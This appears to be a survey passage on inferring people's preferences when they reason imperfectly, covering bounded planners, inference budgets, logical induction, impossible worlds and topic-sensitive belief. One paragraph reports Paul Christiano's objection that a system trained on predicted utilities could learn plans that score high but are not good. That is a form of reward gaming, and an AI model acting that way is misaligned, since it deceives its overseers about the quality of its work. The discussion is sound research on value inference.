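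The comparison with people is better evidence of whether the bounded-planner method is psychologically realistic. Eight people watched ten walks through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the walker wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the bounded-planner method and at 0.51 with those of the assisted Boltzmann observer. When a walker turned back for a forgotten key, the Boltzmann observer treated this as noise and still gave a high probability to the wrong gem. In a separate test with five players, the bounded-planner method identified the goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the word game. These are small pilot studies, but the players were real people.

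*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers the computational budget of a given person or group. It uses "anytime" algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they stop and improve it if they continue. A 20-step search also produces the answers for all smaller budgets, so testing every budget up to 20 takes no more computation than testing 20 alone.

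They illustrate the advantage with someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes for the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. The best route to the orange star is no longer than when it was easy to find, so the Boltzmann formula predicts no change in her behaviour. A program that took her limited computation into account could give her a hint about which way to turn.

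Their first experiment used simulated people looking for exits in a maze, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Their model predicted 44 per cent of the next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It also inferred the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. So the budgets were easier to infer than what the simulated people wanted, even though the model of planning was exactly right.

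The gains were much smaller with real people. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, while a model that adjusted how much players trust search over habit predicted 43.77 per cent. In a game where one player describes a colour and the other picks it out of three, the budget is the number of times a player reasons about what the other will understand. When players were grouped by skill, the budget model was 84.0 per cent accurate and a Boltzmann model was 83.9 per cent accurate. When the game's rounds were grouped by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse.

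The inferred budgets seem to measure something real. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. But the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win, so the chess experiment doesn't test whether allowing for budgets improves inferences about what people want.

People may also plan around their own limits. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) gives the example of a captain who can sail to port A, worth 10, port B, worth 5, or port C, worth 1, but loses 100 if she enters shark-infested water. The route to A is safe if she makes no mistakes. She is tired and knows she might make some, so she goes to B by a route with more room for error. A perfect navigator with her reward function would go to A, so an observer who assumes perfect navigation will rule out her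 real reward function, however many voyages it sees. The paper instead treats mental effort as a penalty for departing from an easy habit. It cites a proof by Zahavy and colleagues that, in general, adjusting an ordinary reward function can't produce the same effect.

### Recent work

Researchers have since made these models more flexible. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) keeps the limited search of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues but removes the fixed list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes goals as short computer programs and allows for limits in both choosing actions and planning movements. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of the person automatically and adjusts it to the question at hand, although it still assumes that she acts rationally given the model. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026)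 looks for the situations that best reveal how someone plans, as the offer about 8057 did for the woman with the wager.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of people whose foresight varies. Kim, Jeong and colleagues fitted it to the behaviour of 52 people crossing a road in one simulator and 47 people overtaking cars on a highway in another. The model has a single reward function and several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for anything later. It mixes the planners in proportions that depend on the situation, so the same person can look further ahead in one place than in another.

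On episodes that the model hadn't seen, its most likely action matched the person's 65 per cent of the time at the crossing and 72 per cent on the highway. A standard method with unlimited foresight matched 55 and 63 per cent. Some of the improvement came from letting foresight vary within an episode, since a version with fixed foresight matched 62 and 68 per cent. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did best, at 69 and 79 per cent.

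The reward functions matter more than these scores for the question of what people value. The rewards inferred with limited and unlimited foresight had correlations of about 0.75 at the crossing and 0.86 on the highway, roughly as high as those between two training runs of the same method. In these tasks, a more realistic model of planning predicted people's behaviour better without much changing what they seemed to want. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so we can't say which estimate was closer. At the crossing, the inferred reward was always higher for walking on than for standing still, even in situations where people mostly waited. This fits the view that they wanted to get across and stopped because of the traffic, but the method with unlimited foresight gave the same result.

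Kim and colleagues also found that people whose foresight varied less were more anxious, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer significant after controlling for task performance. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when there was a car ahead. That measure varied considerably between training runs, so the finding needs confirmation.

### What a budget leaves out

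Limited search explains mistakes that more search would correct. But someone who has left a relevant fact out of her picture of the problem can still miss it however long she searches.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who consider only some of the objects on the road but plan perfectly given those. A driver is more likely to choose a set of objects that is small and leads to good results, but habit also influences her choice. Someone used to driving in southern California might ignore ice and plan a route straight over it, without considering that she could skid into a parked car.

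An observer who assumes that the driver sees everything might try to explain her behaviour as a liking for ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave such an observer the driver's true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust her noise and discount rate. It still couldn't reproduce her behaviour. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the best-fitting model mostly avoided one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

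When the observer instead modelled attention, it could often recover the drivers' habits, including from simulated driving in ten real traffic scenes. In the simpler driving task, it was less successful at recovering a tendency to ignore parked cars, because hitting one is so serious that drivers usually attend to them anyway. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the observer already knew what the drivers wanted, and had each driver keep the same picture for the whole journey. They also haven't yet tested the method on human drivers.

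Models of attention don't explain why wording affects a choice. The driver's possible mental pictures of the road depend on what is there, not on how anyone describes it. Similarly, if a program represents "90 out of 100 patients survive" and "10 out of 100 patients die" as the same outcome, its planner will choose the same treatment after either description, however much computation it can use.

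The woman with the wager might refuse to bet that 8051 is composite, but accept at once if the offer is about 90² − 7², which she knows how to factor. A model in which she divides by one prime after another treats the two offers alike, because both expressions equal 8051. To fit her choices, the model would have to give her a budget of fewer than 23 divisions for the first offer and at least 23 for the second, which implies that she worked harder on the offer she found easy. A better model would need to include how she represents each description and which method it brings to mind.

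## Assigning probabilities to unproved logical claims

The woman with the wager has tried ten divisors of 8051 without finding a factor, but she still has to decide how much a bet that it is composite is worth. The examples so far have mostly set her credence at 0.5 without justifying that number. The usual axioms of probability can't provide a better one, because they require a credence of 1 in any claim that follows from the rules of arithmetic, as this one does.

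Leonard Savage raised this difficulty for his own theory in 1967. Hacking's example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π comes from him. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces to Savage the ideas that a better theory should take account of the effort that thinking takes, and that it should let someone who cannot work out the digit be about 10 per cent confident that it is a 7.

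The axioms do not allow this, because under them a person can never be more confident of a claim than of something it implies. If the digit is not a 7, then the claim that it is a 7 implies every other claim. Someone who gave that claim a probability of 10 per cent would have to give every other claim at least 10 per cent, including the claim that she was about to win a billion dollars.

### Weakening the axioms

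Hacking required a person's probabilities to be consistent only with the logical relations she has established. Until she has shown that A implies B, she may be more confident of A than of B. The woman can then be 50 per cent confident that 8051 is composite until she finds a factor, when she must become certain. But she could also start at 1 per cent or 99 per cent. As Garrabrant and colleagues object, the rule leaves open how to assign probabilities before a proof is found.

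In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed adding a new sentence to the language for each logical relation, such as "A entails B". A person can give this sentence any probability, as she would a sentence about the weather. One condition makes it behave like a statement of entailment:

P(B | A and "A entails B") = 1

Let A be the rules of arithmetic, which the woman is certain of, and let B be the claim that 8051 is composite. If she is 50 per cent confident that A entails B, she must be at least 50 per cent confident of B. When she finds that 83 is a factor of 8051, she learns that "A entails B" is true, and the ordinary rule for learning from evidence raises her confidence in B to 100 per cent.

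Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein developed general relativity. Their credence in the anomaly was already 1, so updating on it could not have raised their credence in the theory. On Garber's account, their credence in the theory rose when they learned that it implied the anomaly.

However, a person in Garber's model still knows every truth of propositional logic, unlike the people in the light-bulb experiment. Garber's condition also doesn't determine how confident she should be in an entailment she hasn't proved.

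One might hope to keep the axioms and just write a very good program to calculate the probabilities. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this is impossible even with unlimited time. They consider Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose a program could calculate, as accurately as we like, probabilities that gave 1 to every theorem and obeyed the usual addition rule. We could then do the following:

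1. List all the sentences of arithmetic.
2. Take them in order, and choose either each sentence or its negation, so that the probability of all the choices together stays above zero. At least one option always works, and the program will eventually find it.
3. The choices then form a complete and consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, including all the theorems.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a set, so the original program cannot exist.

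A program can still produce a series of estimates that converges to suitable probabilities, but we can't tell at any stage how close the current estimate is. Mercier and colleagues consider such probabilities useless in practice for finite reasoners, and contrast them with large-sample statistics, where we often know how fast the errors shrink. Such a program also needs a way to choose its estimates in the meantime, and logical induction is a theory of how to choose them well.

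### Prices on sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. On day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 50 cents represents a probability of 0.5.

A slow theorem prover adds to a public list of proven sentences. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

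A trader is a strategy for making money from the reasoner by issuing orders each day based on the prices so far. The criterion covers only traders for which a program can prepare the orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

Traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. At any lower price the sentence is true, so its shares are underpriced, and at 50 cents or more it is false, so they are worthless. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. If its orders must change gradually, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

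Many sentences remain unproved on any given day, so a trader's shares have a range of possible values. The range contains the shares' value under every assignment of true and false to sentences that makes all the listed theorems true and gives words like "and" and "not" their usual meaning. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it can gain without limit while risking only a bounded amount. The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

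A trader can profit by buying sentences that are never proved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of the two is true in every truth assignment consistent with what has been proved, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the reasoner never corrected these prices, the trader could keep buying and gain without limit.

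Logical uncertainty weakens a familiar argument for the axioms of probability, which is that anyone who violates them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is bound to lose money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that a bookmaker can construct one by knowing a single logical fact that the other person doesn't. Only a logically omniscient person could be safe from every bookmaker. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to bookmakers with limited time to think.

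Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the criterion. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, including more of them each day, and sets prices that this combined trader cannot exploit.

### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. These limits obey the axioms of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0.

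A logical inductor can also assign high probabilities to claims before they are proved. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. For each input n, we can prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, but this may take far more than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of the claim about input n nevertheless approaches $1 as n grows. If that price fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect at least 10 cents of profit, never risking more than a dollar.

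If a sequence of claims has no pattern that a trader could use, the prices approach how often the claims are true. For example, the price of "this digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for a sequence of very remote digits, if no efficient method picks out positions where 7s are more or less common.

Similar reasoning suggests a credence for the woman with the wager. About 11 per cent of whole numbers near 8,000 are prime. If she knows this, then before dividing she could reasonably be 89 per cent confident that 8051 is composite, and option A would be worth $89 to her. But roughly 70 per cent of numbers this size with no prime factor below 30 are prime, so after ten failed divisions her credence should fall to about 30 per cent, and she should prefer the certain $60. If she continued to 83, she would find a factor and become certain that 8051 is composite. Each of these credences is sensible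 given what she has worked out, even though the first ten divisions make her less confident of a true claim.

The theorem about frequencies does not itself imply any of these figures, because it concerns the limit of an infinite sequence. The criterion does not set a date by which the price of "8051 is composite" must be accurate. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so its prices for the first million days could be arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, has poor bounds on how long its prices take to become accurate, and has no method for selecting which claims to work on. It therefore does not provide the method Savage wanted for deciding whether computing a digit is worth the cost.

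A program that assigns probabilities to logical claims cannot become certain of every true generalisation about whole numbers just by checking more and more cases. Mercier and colleagues show that if it could, it would have to assign probability 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can compute it.

The criterion therefore rules out almost no human behavior. A person makes only finitely many choices in her life, and any pattern of mistakes in them is compatible with her being a logical inductor who would have done better later. Logical induction is more useful as a standard for a reasoner that can keep working on a problem indefinitely.

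### Equivalent sentences with different prices

Because prices attach to sentences, equivalent sentences can have different prices. Suppose that on day 5 the price of φ is 40 cents and the price of "not not φ" is 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys the cheaper of the two and sells the dearer, in amounts equal to the difference in price:

- It buys 0.2 shares of φ for 8 cents.
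- It sells 0.2 shares of "not not φ" for 12 cents.
- If φ is true, it receives 20 cents on the first and owes 20 cents on the second. If φ is false, it receives and owes nothing.

The trader has made 4 cents without risk. In general, if the difference in price is δ, the trader makes δ². If the difference were 20 cents or more on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would have no limit, so the difference must shrink to zero. On any particular day, however, the difference can be any size.

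Other equivalences take some work to prove. A logical inductor might price "8051 is composite" at 50 cents and "90² − 7² is composite" at 90 cents. Until the theorem prover has shown that the two are equivalent, a trader who bought the first and sold the second would be taking a risk, because some of the assignments still under consideration make only one of them true. After that, the same strategy earns 16 cents a day for as long as the gap remains. The reasoner's beliefs can therefore be hyperintensional at every finite stage but become intensional in the limit.

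### Utility over impossible outcomes

If a person can assign probability to logically impossible situations, an observer inferring her preferences has to decide which situations her utilities cover. Jessica Taylor, who helped develop logical induction, wrote a post comparing AI systems that choose actions their users would approve of with systems that pursue long-run goals. In the discussion, one participant, apparently the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, proposed explaining irrational behaviour by limited computation and a "logical prior", a person's starting probabilities for logical claims.

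The proposal starts with a perfect reasoner playing a game, where O is the set of final outcomes. Her strategy produces a probability distribution μ over the outcomes, and M is the set of all the distributions she could have produced. The utility functions that would make her choice optimal are:

C(μ) = {u : E_μ[u] ≥ E_ν[u] for every ν in M}

Many functions usually qualify, but the set typically narrows as the game becomes more complex. The observer picks one from the middle.

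For someone who reasons imperfectly, the proposal enlarges O to a set Ō that also includes "impossible possible worlds", outcomes that logic rules out but she may not have. (Philosophers use similar worlds in theories of belief.) There are now two sets of probabilities for the chance events in the game. The first, p, belongs to the person and includes her uncertainty about logic. The second, p\*, belongs to a logically omniscient reasoner and gives probability only to outcomes in O. The person must not have ruled out anything that p\* allows. The inference then has two steps:

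1. Using p, find a utility function ū on all of Ō that makes her behaviour optimal.
2. Discard the utilities of the impossible outcomes, which leaves a utility function u on O.

In the wager, Ō includes outcomes where 8051 is prime and option A pays nothing. If she gives them a probability of 0.5, a simple desire for money explains why she chose B. Once the observer discards those outcomes, A always pays $100, so the same desire would have led her to choose A.

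The proposal gives the example of an ill person choosing between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one. Three facts describe the outcome.

| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| o₁: the treatment that the laws of physics favour | Conventional | Homeopathic |
| o₂: the treatment that a controlled experiment favoured | Conventional | Homeopathic |
| o₃: the pill she takes | Conventional | Homeopathic |

The example assumes that a controlled experiment always favours the treatment that works, so only four of the eight combinations are possible, those with o₁ = o₂. In practice this would be very likely rather than logically necessary, a caveat included in the proposal. The person wants the pill that works, so ū is 1 when o₃ = o₁ and 0 otherwise. She starts 90 per cent confident that homeopathy works, then hears that the experiment favoured conventional medicine (o₂ = 0).

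If she has no time to think, she doesn't see what the experiment has to do with the question and treats o₁ and o₂ as independent. She is still 90 per cent confident in homeopathy, so she takes the homeopathic pill, which has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the conventional pill.

At first, she thinks the experiment might show either which treatment works (o₁ = o₂) or which one doesn't (o₁ = 1 − o₂). If she has time to work this out, she correctly reasons that o₁ = o₂. She then concludes that conventional medicine works and takes the conventional pill.

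Now suppose she has time to think on only one occasion in ten. She will take the homeopathic pill nine times out of ten, and an observer who assumed logical omniscience would probably infer that she likes homeopathic pills. An observer who knew p could instead infer that she wants whatever works. After removing the impossible outcomes, it would have these utilities:

| Possible outcome (o₁, o₂, o₃) | Utility |
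|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0): conventional medicine works and she takes it | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1): conventional medicine works and she takes the homeopathic pill | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0): homeopathy works and she takes the conventional pill | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1): homeopathy works and she takes it | 1 |

When she is hurried, she assigns 90 per cent probability to the impossible combination o₁ = 1 and o₂ = 0, so her choices mainly reflect utilities that the observer will discard. The proposal therefore predicts that the inferred utility function will depend mostly on choices she has thought about. If she never had time to think, the observer could not tell from her choices whether she wanted a pill that works or liked homeopathic pills.

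The example also depends on knowing p. According to the proposal, inferring the prior and the utility function together could cause overfitting, since a suitable prior could explain almost any hasty choice.

The proposal applies the same idea to moral questions. An alien species might consider red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent, while its members disagree about blue cubes. If they would all decide after enough thought that blue cubes are sacred, the observer should treat their present disagreement as logical uncertainty and give blue cubes a positive value. This seems reasonable if every sensible way of thinking about blue cubes leads to the same answer, but if the answer depends on which arguments the aliens hear first, they have no settled fact to be uncertain about.

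### Christiano's objections

In the same discussion, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that inferring goals from plans might be a useful ingredient, but he doubted that it could directly produce a satisfactory utility function. He gave the example of a committee whose members have already reached an efficient compromise. Their decisions maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, which an observer can try to infer. But most real committees have not reached such a compromise, and Christiano could not see how their actual decisions would reveal the one they would reach, unless the observer worked out how they would deliberate and followed that process to its end. He preferred to rely on deliberation itself, which requires predicting what people would conclude but does not require a theory of how their minds are organised.

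The reply was that a good method of inference would recover the results of long deliberation without anyone specifying the conditions under which it happens. That is an advantage over Christiano's approach, which needs a detailed description of the person and her surroundings while she thinks. But the homeopathy example does not show that the method can do this, because the example provides the prior that an observer would need to discover.

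Christiano also argued that the calculation for a real human would be far too complex to carry out. The proposal was to train a program on simulated agents with known utility functions and then apply it to people. He objected that this assumes a lot about how well what the program learns from simulated agents would apply to humans. The answer was to simulate agents that have adapted to their environments, as people have. This might help, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

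His last objection was about using the inferred utilities. A program may predict them as well as any efficient program can and still be inaccurate, because some properties are very hard to detect. A system trained on its predictions could learn to produce plans that get high predicted utilities but are not good. The proposal had relied on the ability to generate example situations with their correct utilities, and its author conceded that this was not enough.

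### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Both O and Ō consist of complete outcomes, but Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent need not assign values to complete worlds. He criticises the view that a utility function must be a computable function of the physical state of the whole universe. He doubts that people have such a function, even approximately, and finds it more plausible that they have expectations about particular propositions.

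In his main example, pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that evaluates complete histories can search each one for the day of the press, but if the button is never pressed, the search never ends. Therefore, no program can compute this utility function for every history.

An agent that values propositions only has to keep updating its expectations, without searching whole histories. If it is 90 per cent confident that it will press the button at some point, and assigns a value of 10 to that being true and −10 to its being false, the prospect is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If it had assigned a total probability of 45 per cent to pressing on days that then pass without a press, its confidence that it will ever press falls to 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent, and the value falls to about 6.4.

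Demski bases this on Jeffrey's decision theory, in the form axiomatised by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The theory starts with propositions and the operations "and", "or" and "not". It does not require complete worlds, which would be propositions that settle every question. This seems to suit people well, since someone choosing between a wager and $60 does not consider the state of the entire universe.

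But a theory without worlds can still assume logical omniscience. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the propositions form a Boolean algebra, in which claims that are equivalent by the laws of "and", "or" and "not" are the same element. "She wins" and "she wins, and either it rains or it doesn't" therefore have the same probability and value. We could leave the laws of arithmetic out of the algebra and treat "8051 is composite" as an open question, but the agent would still know all of propositional logic, as in Garber's model.

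Demski prefers the version that uses logical induction. The agent may update its expectations of utility in any way that traders cannot too easily exploit. Equivalent sentences can lead to different expectations at a finite stage. He admits that if waiting had real benefits, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while believing that it would eventually press it. Logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions that no computation can settle.

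In a review published beneath *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the reviewer agrees that utility should not have to be a function of microscopic physics, but considers the case for Jeffrey and Bolker's framework incomplete. In the reviewer's view, a full theory would specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values, and would include a proof of something useful about agents that follow it. The reviewer also doubts that we need utility functions that no program can compute.

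Valuing propositions does not always avoid the problem of computability either. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent will press the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability that the agent will press the button by any given day. But the probability that the agent will ever press it is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy.

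Demski says he wants to allow for the widest range of rational preferences, so that a theory does not exclude any that people actually have. The reviewer is right that this leaves most of the theory unwritten, including the part an observer would need to infer anyone's values. Still, Demski's suggestion that people attach value to propositions does not depend on uncomputable utility functions, which matter little for ordinary choices such as the wager.

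### The observer's own uncertainty

An observer trying to infer a person's values, like the person herself, cannot work out every logical consequence of what it knows. It therefore often cannot finish calculating how likely her actions would be under each hypothesis about her values. Assuming that people search only briefly makes the calculations easier, but it doesn't help when the observer cannot match the person's reasoning, as when a chess student tries to understand a grandmaster.

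*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a similar point about an AI system's statements about its own predictions. The question of whether the system's probability for an event lies between two given numbers has a definite answer, which could be found with enough computation. With limited computation, the system can only assign probabilities to the possible answers.

Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses about the woman with the wager equally likely. It has calculated that under the first, she would refuse with probability 0.9. The second describes a long search for factors, and the observer hasn't had time to simulate that search. The observer thinks the search is equally likely to make her refuse with probability 0.9 or 0.1, so it uses the average, 0.5. If she refuses, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64 per cent.

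When the observer later finishes the simulation, the probability of the first hypothesis falls back to 50 per cent if the answer is 0.9 and rises to 90 per cent if it is 0.1. The observer has changed its mind about her without seeing her do anything new. Astronomers likewise changed their minds about general relativity when they learned that it explained what was already known about Mercury's orbit.

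Suppose the simulation is still unfinished and she refuses ten similar offers, with the same unknown probability each time. If an observer used 0.5 for every refusal, it would calculate that all ten have a probability of about 0.1 per cent under the second hypothesis. It would then be 99.7 per cent confident in the first, and would almost rule out a hypothesis that might explain her behaviour well. The mistake is to treat the ten results as independent when they all depend on the same unfinished calculation. If the true figure is 0.9, ten refusals have a probability of about 35 per cent, and if it is 0.1, their probability is almost zero. The average is about 17 per cent, so the observer should be only 67 per cent confident in the first hypothesis.

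## Models in which belief distinguishes logically equivalent claims

The third main response to logical omniscience makes the contents of belief more fine-grained than sets of possible worlds. "Ninety survive" and "ten die" are true at the same worlds, but if they express different propositions, a person can believe one without believing the other. This explains cases like that of the physicians who favoured surgery after reading about survival. More computing time would not have helped them, because they had no long calculation to finish.

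A smaller change is to use a neighbourhood model, which drops Hintikka's rule and lists the propositions a person believes, with no conditions on the list. She can then believe that it is cold and wet without believing that it is wet. But each proposition on the list is still a set of worlds, so "ninety survive" and "ten die" are the same proposition. Berto (2022) makes this complaint in *Topics of Thought* about a neighbourhood model of working and long-term memory by Balbiani and colleagues.

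Fragmentation has a similar difficulty. If each fragment is a set of worlds, any fragment containing the information that ninety survive also contains the information that ten die. It is hard to believe that a physician has temporarily lost track of what the sentence about deaths means, which is the explanation Stalnaker could offer.

Three pairs of claims will help us to compare the alternatives:

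- Order: "Lisa is rich and happy" and "Lisa is happy and rich".
- Framing: "90 out of 100 patients survive the operation" and "10 out of 100 patients die".
- Difficulty: "7 + 5 = 12" and Fermat's Last Theorem.

A realistic model should let someone believe one of the framing claims without the other, and the simple theorem without the hard one. It probably shouldn't let someone believe only one of the two claims about Lisa, at least if they have understood both sentences.

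### Awareness

In 1988 Fagin and Halpern proposed adding a list of sentences, the awareness set, to the standard model. Let D again be the set of worlds compatible with a person's beliefs, and let S be her awareness set. She implicitly believes A if D ⊆ |A|, which is Hintikka's rule. She explicitly believes A if and only if:

D ⊆ |A| and A ∈ S

This separates all three pairs, since S can be any set of sentences. We can put "90 out of 100 patients survive" in S and leave out the sentence about deaths, and we can do the same with the two theorems and the two sentences about Lisa.

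Berto and Özgün think this draws too many distinctions for modeling framing effects. Someone who actively believes that Lisa is rich and happy is already thinking about Lisa's wealth and mood, so she has all she needs to believe that Lisa is happy and rich. They accept that sensitivity to order is sometimes useful. A shopper who reads down a list of search results and buys the first satisfactory item might have bought something else if the list had been in a different order. If we treat the list as one long conjunction, a model of the shopper has to distinguish between different orders of the same conjuncts.

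A stricter version of the theory makes a person aware of a sentence if and only if she is aware of all the basic sentences in it. She is then aware of both claims about Lisa or of neither. But awareness still applies to sentences, and Berto and Özgün want to allow two different basic sentences to be about the same thing.

In the wager, the woman implicitly believes that 8051 is composite, because it is composite at every world in D, but the sentence is missing from S. "Awareness" is an odd word for what she lacks, since she is wondering whether to bet on the sentence. For the model to fit her case, S has to contain the sentences she has worked out rather than those she has in mind, and it has no account of how she works them out.

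An awareness set can also only remove beliefs. It can represent someone who has no opinion about whether 8051 is prime, but not someone who has miscalculated and believes that it is, unless D is empty. If D is empty, she implicitly believes everything, so S alone determines what she explicitly believes. Halpern and Pucella prove that if D contains even one possible world, everything she explicitly believes must be true at that world.

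Lorini translates his logic, where a person's explicit beliefs are a list of sentences, into awareness logic. Fagin and Halpern take the open worlds as given and use the awareness set to filter what follows from them. Lorini instead derives the open worlds from the list, so his theory explains why those worlds are open.

Implicit belief is still logically omniscient in both theories, so it is a poor description of a person's memory. People don't store every consequence of their beliefs, or every concept needed to state those consequences.

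### Impossible worlds

Hintikka suggested another solution in 1975, and Rantala developed it in 1982. They kept the rule that a person believes whatever is true at every world she leaves open, but allowed some of these worlds to be impossible. An impossible world is a point in the model at which logically inconsistent or incomplete sets of claims hold. In Halpern and Pucella's version, each impossible world i has a list C(i) of the sentences true there, and the list can contain anything. She believes A if and only if:

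- A is true at every possible world in D, and
- A is on the list C(i) for every impossible world i in D.

Impossible worlds seem natural for hard theorems. Before Wiles had a proof, he could not rule out that the axioms of arithmetic were true and Fermat's Last Theorem false. Only an impossible world can fit that description, and 7 + 5 can still equal 12 there. The woman with the wager can likewise leave open an impossible world where 8051 is prime, which explains her choice of B. Unlike an awareness set, this model can also represent someone who believes that 8051 is prime, because that sentence can be true at every world in D.

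The model is less natural for framing. To distinguish the two claims about the operation, the physician would have to consider possible a world where ninety survive but "ten die" is not true. She would reject such a world at once if someone described it to her. The model can reproduce her answers only by treating something she has forgotten to think about as something she considers possible.

Probabilities over impossible worlds also create a problem for inference. Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, argues that under weak assumptions, most of the propositions we can construct from possible and impossible worlds are inexpressible. A small example suggests why. Suppose there are only three sentences, and every combination of them, including none, is a world. Then there are 8 worlds and 256 sets of worlds, but the three sentences express only three of those sets. Many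 probability distributions over the 8 worlds therefore agree on the credence of each sentence. A program that learned all the woman's credences from her bets still couldn't tell which distribution she had.

Some logicians require impossible worlds to obey a logic weaker than classical logic. In a paraconsistent logic, for example, a contradiction does not entail everything, so a person with conflicting beliefs need not believe that Paris is in Peru. But she still believes everything that follows from her beliefs in the weaker logic, however long the proof. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, add that a weaker logic describes the wrong kind of limit. A computer program that generates classical proofs misses theorems because it runs out of time or memory, and no change of logic represents that.

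### Topics

Berto holds that a proposition consists of its topic (what it is about) and the set of worlds where it is true. "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" and "Either Peter passed the exam or he didn't" are both true at every possible world, but only the first is about triangles.

A topic can have other topics as parts, as mathematics includes arithmetic. Write x ⊕ y for the topic that combines x and y, and x ≤ y if x is part of y, so that x ⊕ y = y. The order of combination makes no difference, and combining a topic with itself adds nothing. If t(A) is the topic of A, compound sentences follow two rules:

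- t(not A) = t(A)
- t(A and B) = t(A or B) = t(A) ⊕ t(B)

Words like "not" and "and" add no topic of their own, so "John is not tall" is about John's height, just like "John is tall". "John is tall and handsome" and "John is tall or handsome" are both about his height and looks. Berto uses this to argue against the view that propositions are structures built from the meanings of words. On that view, the proposition that John is not tall has the meaning of "not" as a part, yet someone who thinks that John is not tall is thinking about John, not about negation.

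Let b be the combination of all the topics a person grasps. She believes A if and only if:

D ⊆ |A| and t(A) ≤ b

The theory does not distinguish the claims about Lisa, because they have the same topic and are true at the same worlds. On this theory, anyone who believes "A and B" also believes A, since the topic of A is part of the topic of "A and B". But someone can believe A without believing "A or B", because B may bring in a topic they don't grasp. For the same reason, they can believe A without believing the equivalent claim "A and (B or not B)". The theory explains the case of William III in this way, since he had no concept of nuclear war.

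Berto also describes a version, developed with Özgün, in which people learn. When someone takes in the information that A, the worlds where A is true become more plausible to her than the others, and b becomes b ⊕ t(A). The second change represents her learning about a new topic. Two equivalent pieces of information can therefore affect her beliefs differently if one introduces a new topic.

But the simple theory does not explain framing. A physician grasps both survival and mortality, so under the rule she holds both beliefs about the operation or neither. Berto once thought a theory of roughly this kind was enough to explain typical framing effects, but he has since changed his mind.

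The theory also fails to explain why proofs are difficult, because it implies that people believe a necessary truth as soon as they understand it. Fermat's Last Theorem is true at every possible world, and Wiles grasped its topic long before he proved it, so the theory implies that he already believed it. The woman with the wager knows what 8051 is and what "composite" means, so the theory implies that she believes 8051 is composite and wrongly predicts that she will pick A.

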